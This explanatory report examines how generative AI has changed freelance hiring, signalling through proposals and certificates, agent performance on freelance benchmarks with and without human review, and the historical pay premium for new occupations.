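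Clients had good reason to change how they choose freelancers. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent more time on an application wrote better proposals, and freelancers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals from the AI Bid Writer averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that freelancers spent more time on tended to score lower. By 2024, a better proposal no longer predicted that a freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. Time spent on the application still did, but clients can't see how long a freelancer spent.

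### Who lost when proposals stopped helping

The obvious losers are capable freelancers who used to stand out by writing good proposals. To estimate how much they could lose, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market. They used each freelancer's bid and time spent on the application to infer the freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so that clients could judge only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

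In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average pay fell by 5 percent. Two estimates explain most of these changes. Visible characteristics accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so clients had little else to judge ability by. More able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better alternatives, so they could not easily win jobs by bidding less.

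These changes in hiring are simulated, not observed. The simulation assumes that proposals are worthless, but real ones kept more than half their value. It also assumes that clients can't adapt in other ways, such as by asking more questions in a chat. In the actual data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated 5 percent drop. But applicants per job also rose from 29 to 63, and the extra competition could have lowered pay on its own.

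Over the shorter period that Cui and colleagues studied, clients seem to have turned to reputation as a substitute for proposals. The association between a freelancer's reputation score and getting a chat rose by 22 percent, while the number of jobs filled, the number completed and the amount clients paid did not change. Relying on reputation protects established freelancers at the expense of beginners, who have no reviews and can no longer make up for this with a careful proposal. Of the freelancers who applied for the coding jobs after ChatGPT's launch, 84 percent had never won a job on the platform, compared with 71 percent before.

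This seems to contradict the Upwork finding that reputation lost importance, but the two results concern different platforms and periods. In the Freelancer.com study, clients gave reputation extra weight only when deciding whom to talk to, not when making the final choice. The Upwork figure may also reflect falling demand for exposed fields rather than clients' opinion of reviews, as explained above. The Freelancer.com data are better for showing how clients compare applicants, because they include everyone who applied for each job.

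Spending a little time editing an AI draft may still improve a freelancer's chance of winning a job. More than three quarters of the AI-written proposals went out within a minute of the click. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of winning was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44 percent. But freelancers probably spend longer on jobs they are well suited to, so Cui and colleagues do not claim that the editing caused the increase.

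### AI skills that leave no record

Freelancers who want to sell AI-related services have to convince clients that they have skills that rarely appear in an old work history. For *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them about how they learn. They recruited on Upwork and accepted only people who had used generative AI to learn new skills, so the study can't show how common the practice is. Participants asked chatbots to draw up study plans, explain a programming language or break a subject into daily steps.

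Several freelancers had trouble proving what they had learned. One said that clients ask for a certificate when a freelancer claims a new skill, and that AI learning tools often don't provide one. Another said that clients feel more confident when they see a certificate from Google. Freelancers who learn privately from a chatbot also have no experienced colleague to name as a reference. Imteyaz and colleagues call these hard-to-prove skills "invisible competencies".

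Freelancers usually get around this by documenting the skill, which takes time or money. Some participants enrolled in courses mainly for the certificate, even when they could have learned much the same from a chatbot. Others can show past work, but someone moving into a new field has none, and taking on a first project with half-learned skills risks a bad review. This makes it harder for displaced writers or translators to move into AI projects, for which clients offer larger budgets.

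### Do certificates, badges and portfolios help?

Certificates have raised freelancers' earnings in the past, mostly by helping them win more valuable projects rather than more projects. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2022) found this in *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, which studied the records of a freelance platform with voluntary skill tests. The freelancers had not become more productive, so the researchers conclude that certificates worked by making clients less unsure about them. An earlier version of the paper, *Do digital skill certificates help new workers enter the market?*, put the increase in project value at up to 10 percent and the number of extra projects at no more than 0.03.

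The two versions differ on who benefits. In the published article, certificates helped experienced freelancers less, because clients could already judge them by their record. The earlier version concluded that certificates were more valuable to people with at least some work experience than to complete beginners. Both may be true if certificates help most after one or two completed projects, but neither version strongly supports advising beginners to collect them. The tests also date from before ChatGPT, when passing one usually meant that the freelancer could do the work unaided.

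A certificate is informative only if it is hard to get without the skill. For example, if 30 percent of applicants can build a reliable chatbot, and 90 percent of them pass a certification test but only 20 percent of the others do, a client can be about 66 percent sure that a certified applicant has the skill (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14)). If the test becomes so easy that 60 percent of unskilled applicants pass, the figure drops to 39 percent, not much better than the 30 percent chance when choosing at random.

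Clients similarly became less likely to prefer certified freelancers after a platform made its certification tests free to help its workers, according to *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*. Certified freelancers' advantage in contract prices also shrank. The clients' caution was justified, since people certified under the new policy were less likely to deliver good work. Inexperienced freelancers lost most because they had no reviews to show clients. Better information about the tests preserved some of the certificates' value.

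Clients will soon learn little from the AI certificates now on offer if nearly everyone who starts the courses finishes them. Upwork gives a "Partner Certified" badge to freelancers who complete courses from selected companies, and displays it in search results and proposals. The courses are often free or discounted, though a free course can still be demanding. Each new partner certificate also earns the freelancer 150 free Connects, the credits used to apply for jobs. OpenAI has launched a course called AI Foundations inside ChatGPT, with a certificate of "job-ready AI skills", and Upwork is one of its pilot partners. Upwork's older certifications are harder to earn. For programmers, Upwork describes a supervised coding test followed by a timed test in a particular language.

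Evidence from outside freelancing is more encouraging. J-PAL's *Improving job seekers' employment and earnings through credible skills signals*, a review of fourteen randomized evaluations, concludes that credible proof of skills, such as assessments, certificates from reputable bodies and standardized references, raised job seekers' employment and earnings. A certificate in AI might not have the same effect, since certificates usually added little in Stephany and colleagues' CV experiment.

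Badges can also work because they cost money. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a large online labour market. Freelancers could pay for a badge with the words "available now", which only a random group of clients could see. Those clients contacted the badge holders more, and the market matched people more efficiently. Free statements about availability had become useless, presumably because everyone made them. The fee works because only freelancers with time to spare gain from paying it. But someone with no AI skills could gain as much as an expert from buying an "AI expert" badge, so a skill badge also needs a test.

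The value of portfolios is harder to assess. Freelancers interviewed by Imteyaz and colleagues say clients value them, and 83 percent of freelancers in the Upwork study had at least one project in theirs. But that study measured portfolios together with education and past jobs, so it can't isolate their effect. AI also makes impressive samples easier to produce. A chatbot that a previous client has reviewed and still uses is more persuasive than a demonstration the freelancer made alone, because it shows that the freelancer's work is useful in practice. Beginners again have the most difficulty getting this kind of evidence.

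Proving AI skill can even hurt a freelancer. Hwang and Yang (2025) found in *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* that disclosing AI use hurt freelancers in creative work and helped those in other fields. A bookkeeper who advertises an automated process is promising speed and fewer errors, but clients may wonder what they are paying for if an illustrator advertises one.

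## What a human adds to an AI agent on freelance projects

Clients can now give a whole project to an AI agent and get finished files back. A freelancer who works with an agent has something to sell only as long as the combined work is better value than the agent's work alone. Two tests on real freelance projects give some idea of when it is.

### Expert feedback on 322 easy jobs

In November 2025, Upwork announced its Human+Agent Productivity Index, which covers more than 300 simple client projects. Its main result was that agents completed up to 70 percent more projects when a human expert gave them feedback. The index appears to be based on *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Upwork researchers released the same month, since the number of projects and the largest gain match. The researchers gave 322 past Upwork jobs to agents running on three models.

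The researchers chose simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price. Top-rated freelancers checked that each description contained everything a worker would need. Upwork says such work makes up less than 6 percent of its sales.

For each job, an expert wrote 5 to 20 requirements, such as "must contain between 90-120 words", and marked how important each one was. An agent completed the job only if its work met every requirement marked critical or important. When it failed, an expert explained what was wrong and the agent tried again, so the human reviewed the work but did none of it directly.

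| Model behind the agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Relative gain | Share of retried failures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 28.9% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 62.5% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 19% |

The 70 percent figure comes from GPT-5, which did worst on its own. The three agents each gained between 11.5 and 14 percentage points, but a similar gain is a larger percentage increase when the starting rate is low.

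Some of the gain may come simply from trying again. Yi and colleagues did not let the agents make a second attempt without feedback, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the expert's comments. If GPT-5 would have fixed 10 percent of its failures just by starting over, the comments account for only about half of its improvement.

Each further round of feedback would probably add less. The researchers gave Claude a third attempt and estimated that no amount of feedback would raise completion above 57 percent. The estimate is very rough because they fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to three data points.

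Results varied widely by field. The table leaves out Gemini, whose overall results were close to GPT-5's.

| Field | Claude alone | Claude with feedback | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% | 84% | 53% | 63% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% | 93% | 50% | 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| Writing | 51% | 61% | 14% | 31% |
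| Sales and marketing | 32% | 47% | 7% | 24% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 42% | 21% | 31% |
| Admin support | 21% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Translation | 17% | 33% | 8% | 17% |

Feedback helped both agents in every field, but some fields had very few jobs. Translation had only 12, so Claude's improvement there amounts to two more jobs.

Translation's place at the bottom is surprising, since clients cut back sharply on human translators after ChatGPT. The all-or-nothing standard may partly explain it. Many requirements concerned file format, and the agents had only simple tools for reading attachments and saving their work. A client may still be happy with a good translation in the wrong format, so a low completion rate does not mean that clients need a human translator.

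In the procedure Yi and colleagues describe, an agent receives the list of requirements along with the job. This gives it an advantage, since few real clients write down everything they will check. Upwork has an interest in showing that agents need human experts, because it makes its money selling those experts' work. The models date from 2025 and are now far behind the best, so the completion rates are mainly useful for comparing agents with and without feedback.

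### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, created by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses more typical freelance projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) advertised in 43 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and bought past projects from 358 experienced freelancers, for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of these and added a few dozen from other sources. The final 240 projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis.

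The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour.

Agents receive the client's brief and files and work without human help. Trained evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried lists of requirements instead, but found that a design could meet all of them and still look unprofessional.

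Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94.4 percent of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are much harder for AI than the jobs Upwork selected for UpBench. GPT-5 completed 19.6 percent of the UpBench jobs but only 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9 percent and 0.8 percent. The two tests used different standards and tools, but those differences alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

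Agents have improved quickly since then. The best one completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six of them, when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores, from July 2026: 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (A slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent, appeared first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that it covered only 218 projects, because the American government restricted access to the model before evaluators could score the rest.)

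Better test conditions probably contributed to the rise. The spending limit per project went from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Agents now get up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticizes each draft and sends it back for revision, much as the human experts did in UpBench.

At these prices, an agent may not be cheaper than a freelancer. Suppose Fable 5 spends $50 on an average project, a third of its limit. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each acceptable result would cost about $316, more than the median freelancer charged. The client would also have to work out which results are acceptable.

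The automation rate does not apply to freelance work as a whole. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, where people probably have an advantage. It also leaves out back-end programming, which agents may do well but evaluators could not easily check in a web browser. The agents also had to match work that freelancers had chosen to sell and researchers had approved, whereas clients who hire a person sometimes get poor work.

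Newer models score much higher on some other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* list 75.5 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65 percent for the top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

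Epoch's average counts partly finished work, so an agent can score well while completing few jobs. Suppose each job has ten requirements and an agent has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet 90 percent of requirements on average, but all ten in only about 35 percent of jobs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In the other 65 percent, a person may be able to finish the job with fairly little work.

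### When a client still pays for a person

Whether a client pays for that work depends on what it costs and what a failure would cost. Yi and colleagues compare an agent alone, an agent with human feedback and a person alone by multiplying the value of a successful result by the chance of success, then subtracting the price. It is easier to see what review is worth if the cost of failure appears directly:

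expected cost = price of the work + chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose an online shop needs a price list for 300 products, and a wrong list would cost it $500 in refunds and lost orders. A freelancer charges $200 and gets the list wrong 5 percent of the time, so the expected cost is $225. An agent makes the list for $10. An expert will review the agent's list for another $60, and this review fixes half of the wrong lists.

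| Agent's success rate | Agent alone | Agent with review | Freelancer alone | Losses that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $410 | $270 | $225 | $200 |
| 40% | $310 | $220 | $225 | $150 |
| 60% | $210 | $170 | $225 | $100 |
| 80% | $110 | $120 | $225 | $50 |
| 90% | $60 | $95 | $225 | $25 |

The shop should hire the freelancer until the agent succeeds about 38 percent of the time, then use the agent with review, and drop the reviewer above 76 percent. The reviewer is just as skilled at 90 percent as at 20, but there are fewer failures left to prevent. In general, review is worth buying only if

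(1 − p) × q × F > r

where p is the agent's success rate, q is the share of failures that the reviewer can rescue, F is the cost of a failure and r is the price of the review.

Freelancers can lose income long before the shop stops paying for review. They used to get $200 for a price list and now get $60 for checking one, so they need more than three times as many orders to earn the same amount, even if their hourly rate hasn't changed.

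The middle stage, where review is the cheapest option, may not exist. In UpBench, only about a fifth of the retried failures passed after feedback. If q is 20 percent in the example, the shop switches straight from the freelancer to the agent alone once the agent succeeds 57 percent of the time. Review isn't worth buying at any success rate unless it rescues at least 28 percent of failures. A paid reviewer could probably do better than the experts in UpBench, who commented on the work but did not correct it themselves.

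Much of a reviewer's value comes from recognizing bad work. A reviewer who can't rescue a wrong list can still stop the shop from publishing it, and the shop can then hire the freelancer for an expected $225 instead of losing $500. If the reviewer spots every failure, review becomes the cheapest option at success rates from 14 to 81 percent, even if only a fifth of failures can be rescued.

AI is not yet good at judging whether finished work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens a project's files and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it to match human evaluators' overall pass rate for older models, then tried it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 and 8.3 percent. Human evaluators therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the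 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted.

In one project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator instead of the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating such programs. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress than for approving work for a client.

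### Will review disappear or move to harder projects?

The example suggests that if agents keep improving, clients will stop paying for human review on one kind of project after another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did on over 6,000 text tasks. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. Freelancers should then get some warning before review in their field stops paying, but they may struggle to find another field where agents are not also improving.

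Reviewers may even speed this up. Yi and colleagues store the experts' comments so that researchers can use them to train agents, which makes the experts' work similar to writing rubrics for AI developers.

The opposing view is that people will move to projects where mistakes do more damage. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, clients leave cheap tasks to an agent, pay for review of more valuable ones and give the most valuable to a person. The larger budgets that OpenAI and Upwork found for AI-related projects fit this view. Brand and Burnham (2026) write in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Someone may still have to find out what the client needs before writing a brief for an agent.

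But a larger project does not automatically need a reviewer for longer as agents improve. On a project ten times as large as the price list, a failure might cost $5,000 and a review $600. The client would still drop the reviewer once the agent succeeded 76 percent of the time, because both costs have grown by the same factor. If the review still cost only $60, it would be worth buying until the agent succeeded almost 98 percent of the time. Review therefore stays worth buying longest where a mistake is expensive but quick to check for, such as a wrong deadline in a contract.

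Longer projects are not necessarily harder for AI either. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers more time. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A freelancer who looks for longer projects to avoid competing with AI may end up in a field where agents do well.

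Better agents might also make better use of a reviewer's comments. In UpBench, Claude fixed 23 percent of the failed jobs it retried, and GPT-5 fixed 19 percent. If they had received feedback on every failure and fixed the same shares, review would have saved 14 percent of all jobs for Claude and 15 percent for GPT-5, even though Claude succeeded twice as often on its own. Better use of feedback can slow the decline in review's value for a while, but once an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on its own, review can save at most one job in ten.

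Recent demand on Upwork offers limited support for the idea that work is moving to harder projects. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, entry-level posts fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for all posts. Entry-level work was less than 9 percent of posts in 2025, so posts for more experienced freelancers must have fallen by about 18 percent. The article also describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20 percent. Some experts can do this, but they are competing for fewer openings than a year ago, even if the average contract is larger.

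## New occupations since 1940 and how their pay premium fades

Learning a new skill is worthwhile only if the extra pay lasts long enough to cover the cost. Generative AI is too recent for us to know how long the extra pay for AI skills will last, but American census records cover many earlier kinds of new work, from designing airplanes to cybersecurity. Autor and colleagues (2026) used these records to measure the pay premium for new work and how it changes as the work gets older.

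### Finding new jobs in census records

People who fill in an American census form describe their jobs in their own words. Census Bureau staff look up each description in an index of about 35,000 job titles to find its occupation code. When several people report a job that fits no title, the staff alert their managers, who add it to the index if it is distinct and common enough. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

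In their earlier study, *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues identified new job titles by comparing successive editions of the index and discarding those that only reworded an old title. They did not know how many people held each title, so they assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5 percent of its workers did new work. On this assumption, about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had a job title that had appeared since 1940.

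The 2026 study uses people's own descriptions of their jobs from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and a large government survey covering 2011 to 2023. A program matched each description to the most similar title in the same occupation. A person counts as doing new work if that title is new and the match is close enough. By this measure, 18.3 percent of workers in the recent survey had titles that had appeared since 1970. The older method gives 33 percent for the same period, so the 60 percent figure is probably too high as well. However, the strict matching rules could make the new estimate too low.

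New work goes disproportionately to people who are young, educated and living in cities. Among workers in the same occupation, industry and county, those with an advanced degree were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than those who had only finished high school. Self-employed people were about 3 points less likely to do it than employees. That may be discouraging for freelancers, but the self-employed also include shopkeepers and farmers.

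### A premium of 1.8 percent

To estimate what new work pays, the researchers compared the annual earnings of 18 million workers, adjusting for the year, personal characteristics, occupation, industry and county. They report the premium in log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small. With an adjustment only for the year, new work paid 15.6 log points more than old work. Comparing people in the same occupation cut the premium to 2.7, and the full set of adjustments cut it to 1.8, or about $1,100 a year on a $60,000 salary.

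Most of the raw gap therefore exists because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. The 1.8 figure excludes the gain from entering such an occupation, so it is more relevant to an accountant who takes up a new speciality within accounting than to a shop assistant who becomes a cybersecurity analyst. It is also based on annual earnings, not adjusted for hours, so some of it may come from longer hours, as most of the extra income from hourly AI projects on Upwork does.

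The average also combines very different jobs. Autor and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each new job title by whether it arose from new technology (such as "database administrator") or from changing tastes and needs (such as "drama therapist"). Technology-linked new work paid 3.8 log points more than old work, compared with a premium of 1.0 log points for other new work.

### Newer titles pay more

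The pay premium was much larger for recent job titles. The table shows the premium in log points, relative to similar workers whose titles existed before 1970. All earnings are from 2011 to 2023.

| When the title appeared | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

If job titles appeared evenly within each period, those in the first row were about 9 years old on average when people answered the survey, and those in the second row about 28. The technology-linked premium fell from 9.1 to 3.9 over those 19 years, so it halved roughly every 15 years. The premium for other new work halved about every 10 or 11 years. By the time titles were around 43 years old, neither kind paid noticeably more than old work.

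The rows are different jobs, but this calculation treats them as stages in the life of the same job. Database administrators may never have earned 9 percent more, even when the title was new, and recent specialities may have paid better from the start. Autor and colleagues think fading is the better explanation because the premium is smaller for older titles in both kinds of new work, and they see no obvious reason why recent titles of both kinds would be inherently better paid. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since recent specialities of both kinds may take more training.

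The pattern also depends on comparing people within an occupation. Without that adjustment, titles from the 1970s have the largest premium of the three groups, at 18 log points. A job can therefore lose its pay advantage over others in the same occupation and still pay well.

### What remains when a new title disappears

To see whether the benefit of new work outlasts the job, Autor and colleagues linked the records of 1.8 million people who worked in both 1940 and 1950. Of those who did new work in 1940, 19 percent also did new work in 1950, compared with 7 percent of those who had not. People who did new work in 1940 were also 1.3 percentage points more likely than similar workers to hold a title that first appeared in the following decade. On average, 4.9 percent of all workers in the sample held such a title.

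People who had done new work in 1940 also earned about 1 percent more than comparable workers, after accounting for whether they did new work in 1950. When the researchers also accounted for earnings in 1940, the advantage fell to 0.7 percent and was only weakly statistically significant. People doing new work in 1950 earned 3.4 percent more in the same comparison, so those who left it kept only about a fifth of the premium.

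The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) presents this as evidence of lasting expertise "rather than positive selection". Autor and colleagues are more cautious. People who entered new work in 1940 may have been more ambitious than others with the same salary, in which case they would have earned more in 1950 anyway.

The result is also only indirect evidence about workers whose job titles disappear. People who left new work during the 1940s had many reasons, including promotion, and most of the titles they left probably still existed. The linked sample contains relatively few women because the matching relies on surnames. If the estimate applies to workers whose titles disappear, someone earning $50,000 would keep an advantage of about $350 a year, which would offset little of the loss from losing the job.

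The end of Flash is a closer parallel for freelancers. In 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that the company would no longer support Flash, which was popular software for building internet applications. Horton and Tambe (2025) followed Flash developers on an online labour market in *The Death of a Technical Skill*. Demand for Flash collapsed, and an earlier version of the study found that hours of Flash work fell sharply. Pay for the remaining work did not fall, because developers left about as quickly as clients did. Younger developers with other skills to fall back on left fastest.

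A freelancer whose speciality is in decline may therefore get fewer orders well before rates fall. Horton and Tambe also found that developers avoided projects in a declining technology unless the pay was substantially higher, since the experience would be of little use later. Flash developers could leave easily because clients still wanted other kinds of programming, but a writer who loses AI editing work may find that related fields are shrinking too.

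### How technologies age

*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) traces 6,259 technologies, rather than job titles, through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job ads. When a technology emerges, 57 percent of the jobs associated with it require a college degree, compared with 34 percent eighty years later.

They argue that educated workers are better at learning a technology while it is still unfamiliar. As it ages, it becomes standardized and other workers can use it too. This helps newcomers but makes early adopters' skills less scarce. Education requirements fall slowly, by about 3 percentage points per decade, but this does not show how fast pay falls. The job ads also cover only recent years, so they compare different technologies of different ages rather than following the same ones over 80 years.

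A technology's presence in the labour market peaks, on average, 35 years after its introduction. If the pay premium for work linked to a technology halves in about 15 years, many of the people who work with it will start after most of the extra pay has gone. The number of jobs can therefore grow while the premium shrinks. If generative AI dated from ChatGPT's launch and followed the average path, the number of jobs connected with it would peak around 2057.

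The pay advantage of skilled workers as a group depends on how often new technologies appear. Hassan and colleagues estimate that 25 to 30 appeared each year before 1970, almost 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In their model, this surge in new technologies raises the pay advantage of college graduates by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010, and the advantage then levels off. For an individual, keeping a premium therefore usually means learning another new skill before the last one becomes common.

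### Would AI skills keep their premium as long?

The census index misses new occupations that never became common. The Census Bureau usually keeps old titles in case someone still reports them, but new titles can take decades to enter the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright listed themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in 1910, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

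A job like prompt engineer, which became famous and faded within about two years, could easily appear and disappear between editions. The matching program would then assign anyone who reported it to another title. The latest edition in the study is from 2018, so the data contain no titles that arose because of ChatGPT.

This makes taking up new work look safer than it is. Suppose ten new specialities appear. Three catch on and pay 9 percent extra for years, and the other seven soon pay nothing extra. A study of the three survivors would find a 9 percent premium, but someone who picked one of the ten at random would expect 2.7 percent. The delay can also bias the figures in the other direction, because a successful title enters the index only after its first few years, when the skill was scarcest and perhaps best paid.

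AI skills may also spread faster than earlier ones. Hassan and colleagues found that technologies reach less dense places slowly, so the most common age of a technology is 34 years in the densest American cities and 48 in the less dense half. A chatbot is available everywhere on the day of its release and can teach people how to use it. Learning to build a reliable AI system still takes time, and no one has yet measured well how quickly the premium for such skills declines.

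The speed makes a large difference to whether learning a skill pays. If a premium starts at P and halves every h years, the total extra pay over T years is

P × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

measured in years of ordinary pay. The table applies this to a premium that starts at 10 percent.

| Time for the premium to halve | Premium after five years | Extra pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 7.9% | 9.6 months' pay |
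| 5 years | 5.0% | 6.5 months' pay |
| 2 years | 1.8% | 3.4 months' pay |

A course that costs four months' pay in fees and lost earnings pays off in the first two rows but not in the third. If the premium halves every two years, only skills that are quick to learn are worth the cost, but other people will also learn those soonest.

### Will people get the new tasks?

In the past, people usually did a new task for a while because nobody had yet built a machine for it. AI that can do many kinds of work might take over new tasks as soon as they appear.

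The main argument that people will keep getting new work is that they always have, even through long periods of automation. New work tends to appear where someone is spending money on something new. During the Second World War, the American government financed large factories in some counties. Autor and colleagues compared these counties with similar ones and found no difference in new work in 1940. By 1950, new work's share of employment was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories, and nearly all of the difference was in technology-linked job titles. Spending on AI could create specialities in the same way.

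Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said that AI had already created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026). *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies 17 occupations in which AI agents create "net new demand" for people, for example to monitor the agents or manage incidents they cause. It cites about 1,500 American openings for AI reviewers and 1,460 for AI workflow designers on the job site Indeed.

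Those numbers are small for a country where more than a million job ads asked for AI skills in 2025. Counting openings also cannot show a net gain, because it leaves out the work lost to agents. Several of the 17 occupations are existing professions with AI added, such as "Senior AI-Augmented Paralegal". In the paper's example, a paralegal who used to spend 70 percent of her time reviewing documents now spends that time directing an agent. A firm may need fewer paralegals as a result.

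History is also a weaker guide than it seems, because the census covers only work done by people. It would miss a new task that machines did from the start. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may create new tasks for machines and that they could not measure these. In a summary of the study, they leave open whether AI will help automation outpace new work even more.

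Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen if AI could do all valuable work. He helped develop the theory that new tasks offset automation, and he has advised the AI company Anthropic on economics since May 2025. For each kind of work, his model has

work done = human labour + computing power / α

where α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. In the long run, as with routine work in the model of Autor, Levy and Murnane, nobody can earn more than the computing would cost. This limit is A × α, where A is the value of a unit of computing power. If $12 of computing can replace an hour of a reviewer's work, clients will not pay a reviewer more than $12 an hour, however new the job is.

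Wages do not fall to zero in this model, because computing power always has other uses. Total wages end up higher than before AI if labour and computing are the only scarce resources, though wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. Restrepo suggests that some work, possibly including hospitality, crafts, literature and design, may stay entirely human because it is not essential to growth. But it stays human only because people do it for less than the computing would cost, so the limit on pay still applies.

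A premium can also end much more abruptly in this model. People whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, but if automation depends only on better software, their pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of those tasks. If computing power is the constraint, the change is gradual. In either case, pay can fall further than it does when other people learn the skill, because competition from people tends to bring pay down to what similar workers earn, while competition from AI can bring it down to the cost of computing, which may be much lower.

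Restrepo assumes that AI can do everything on a fixed list of valuable work, so his model does not address how often new tasks appear or how long AI needs to learn them. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages depend on the speed of automation and on whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

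New tasks could therefore keep appearing while people have less and less new work. If 100 new tasks appear each year and people do each one for 30 years, people have 3,000 of them at any time. If AI doubles the number of new tasks to 200 a year but takes over each one after three years, people have 600. Each task would then have to employ five times as many people to keep total employment in these tasks the same.
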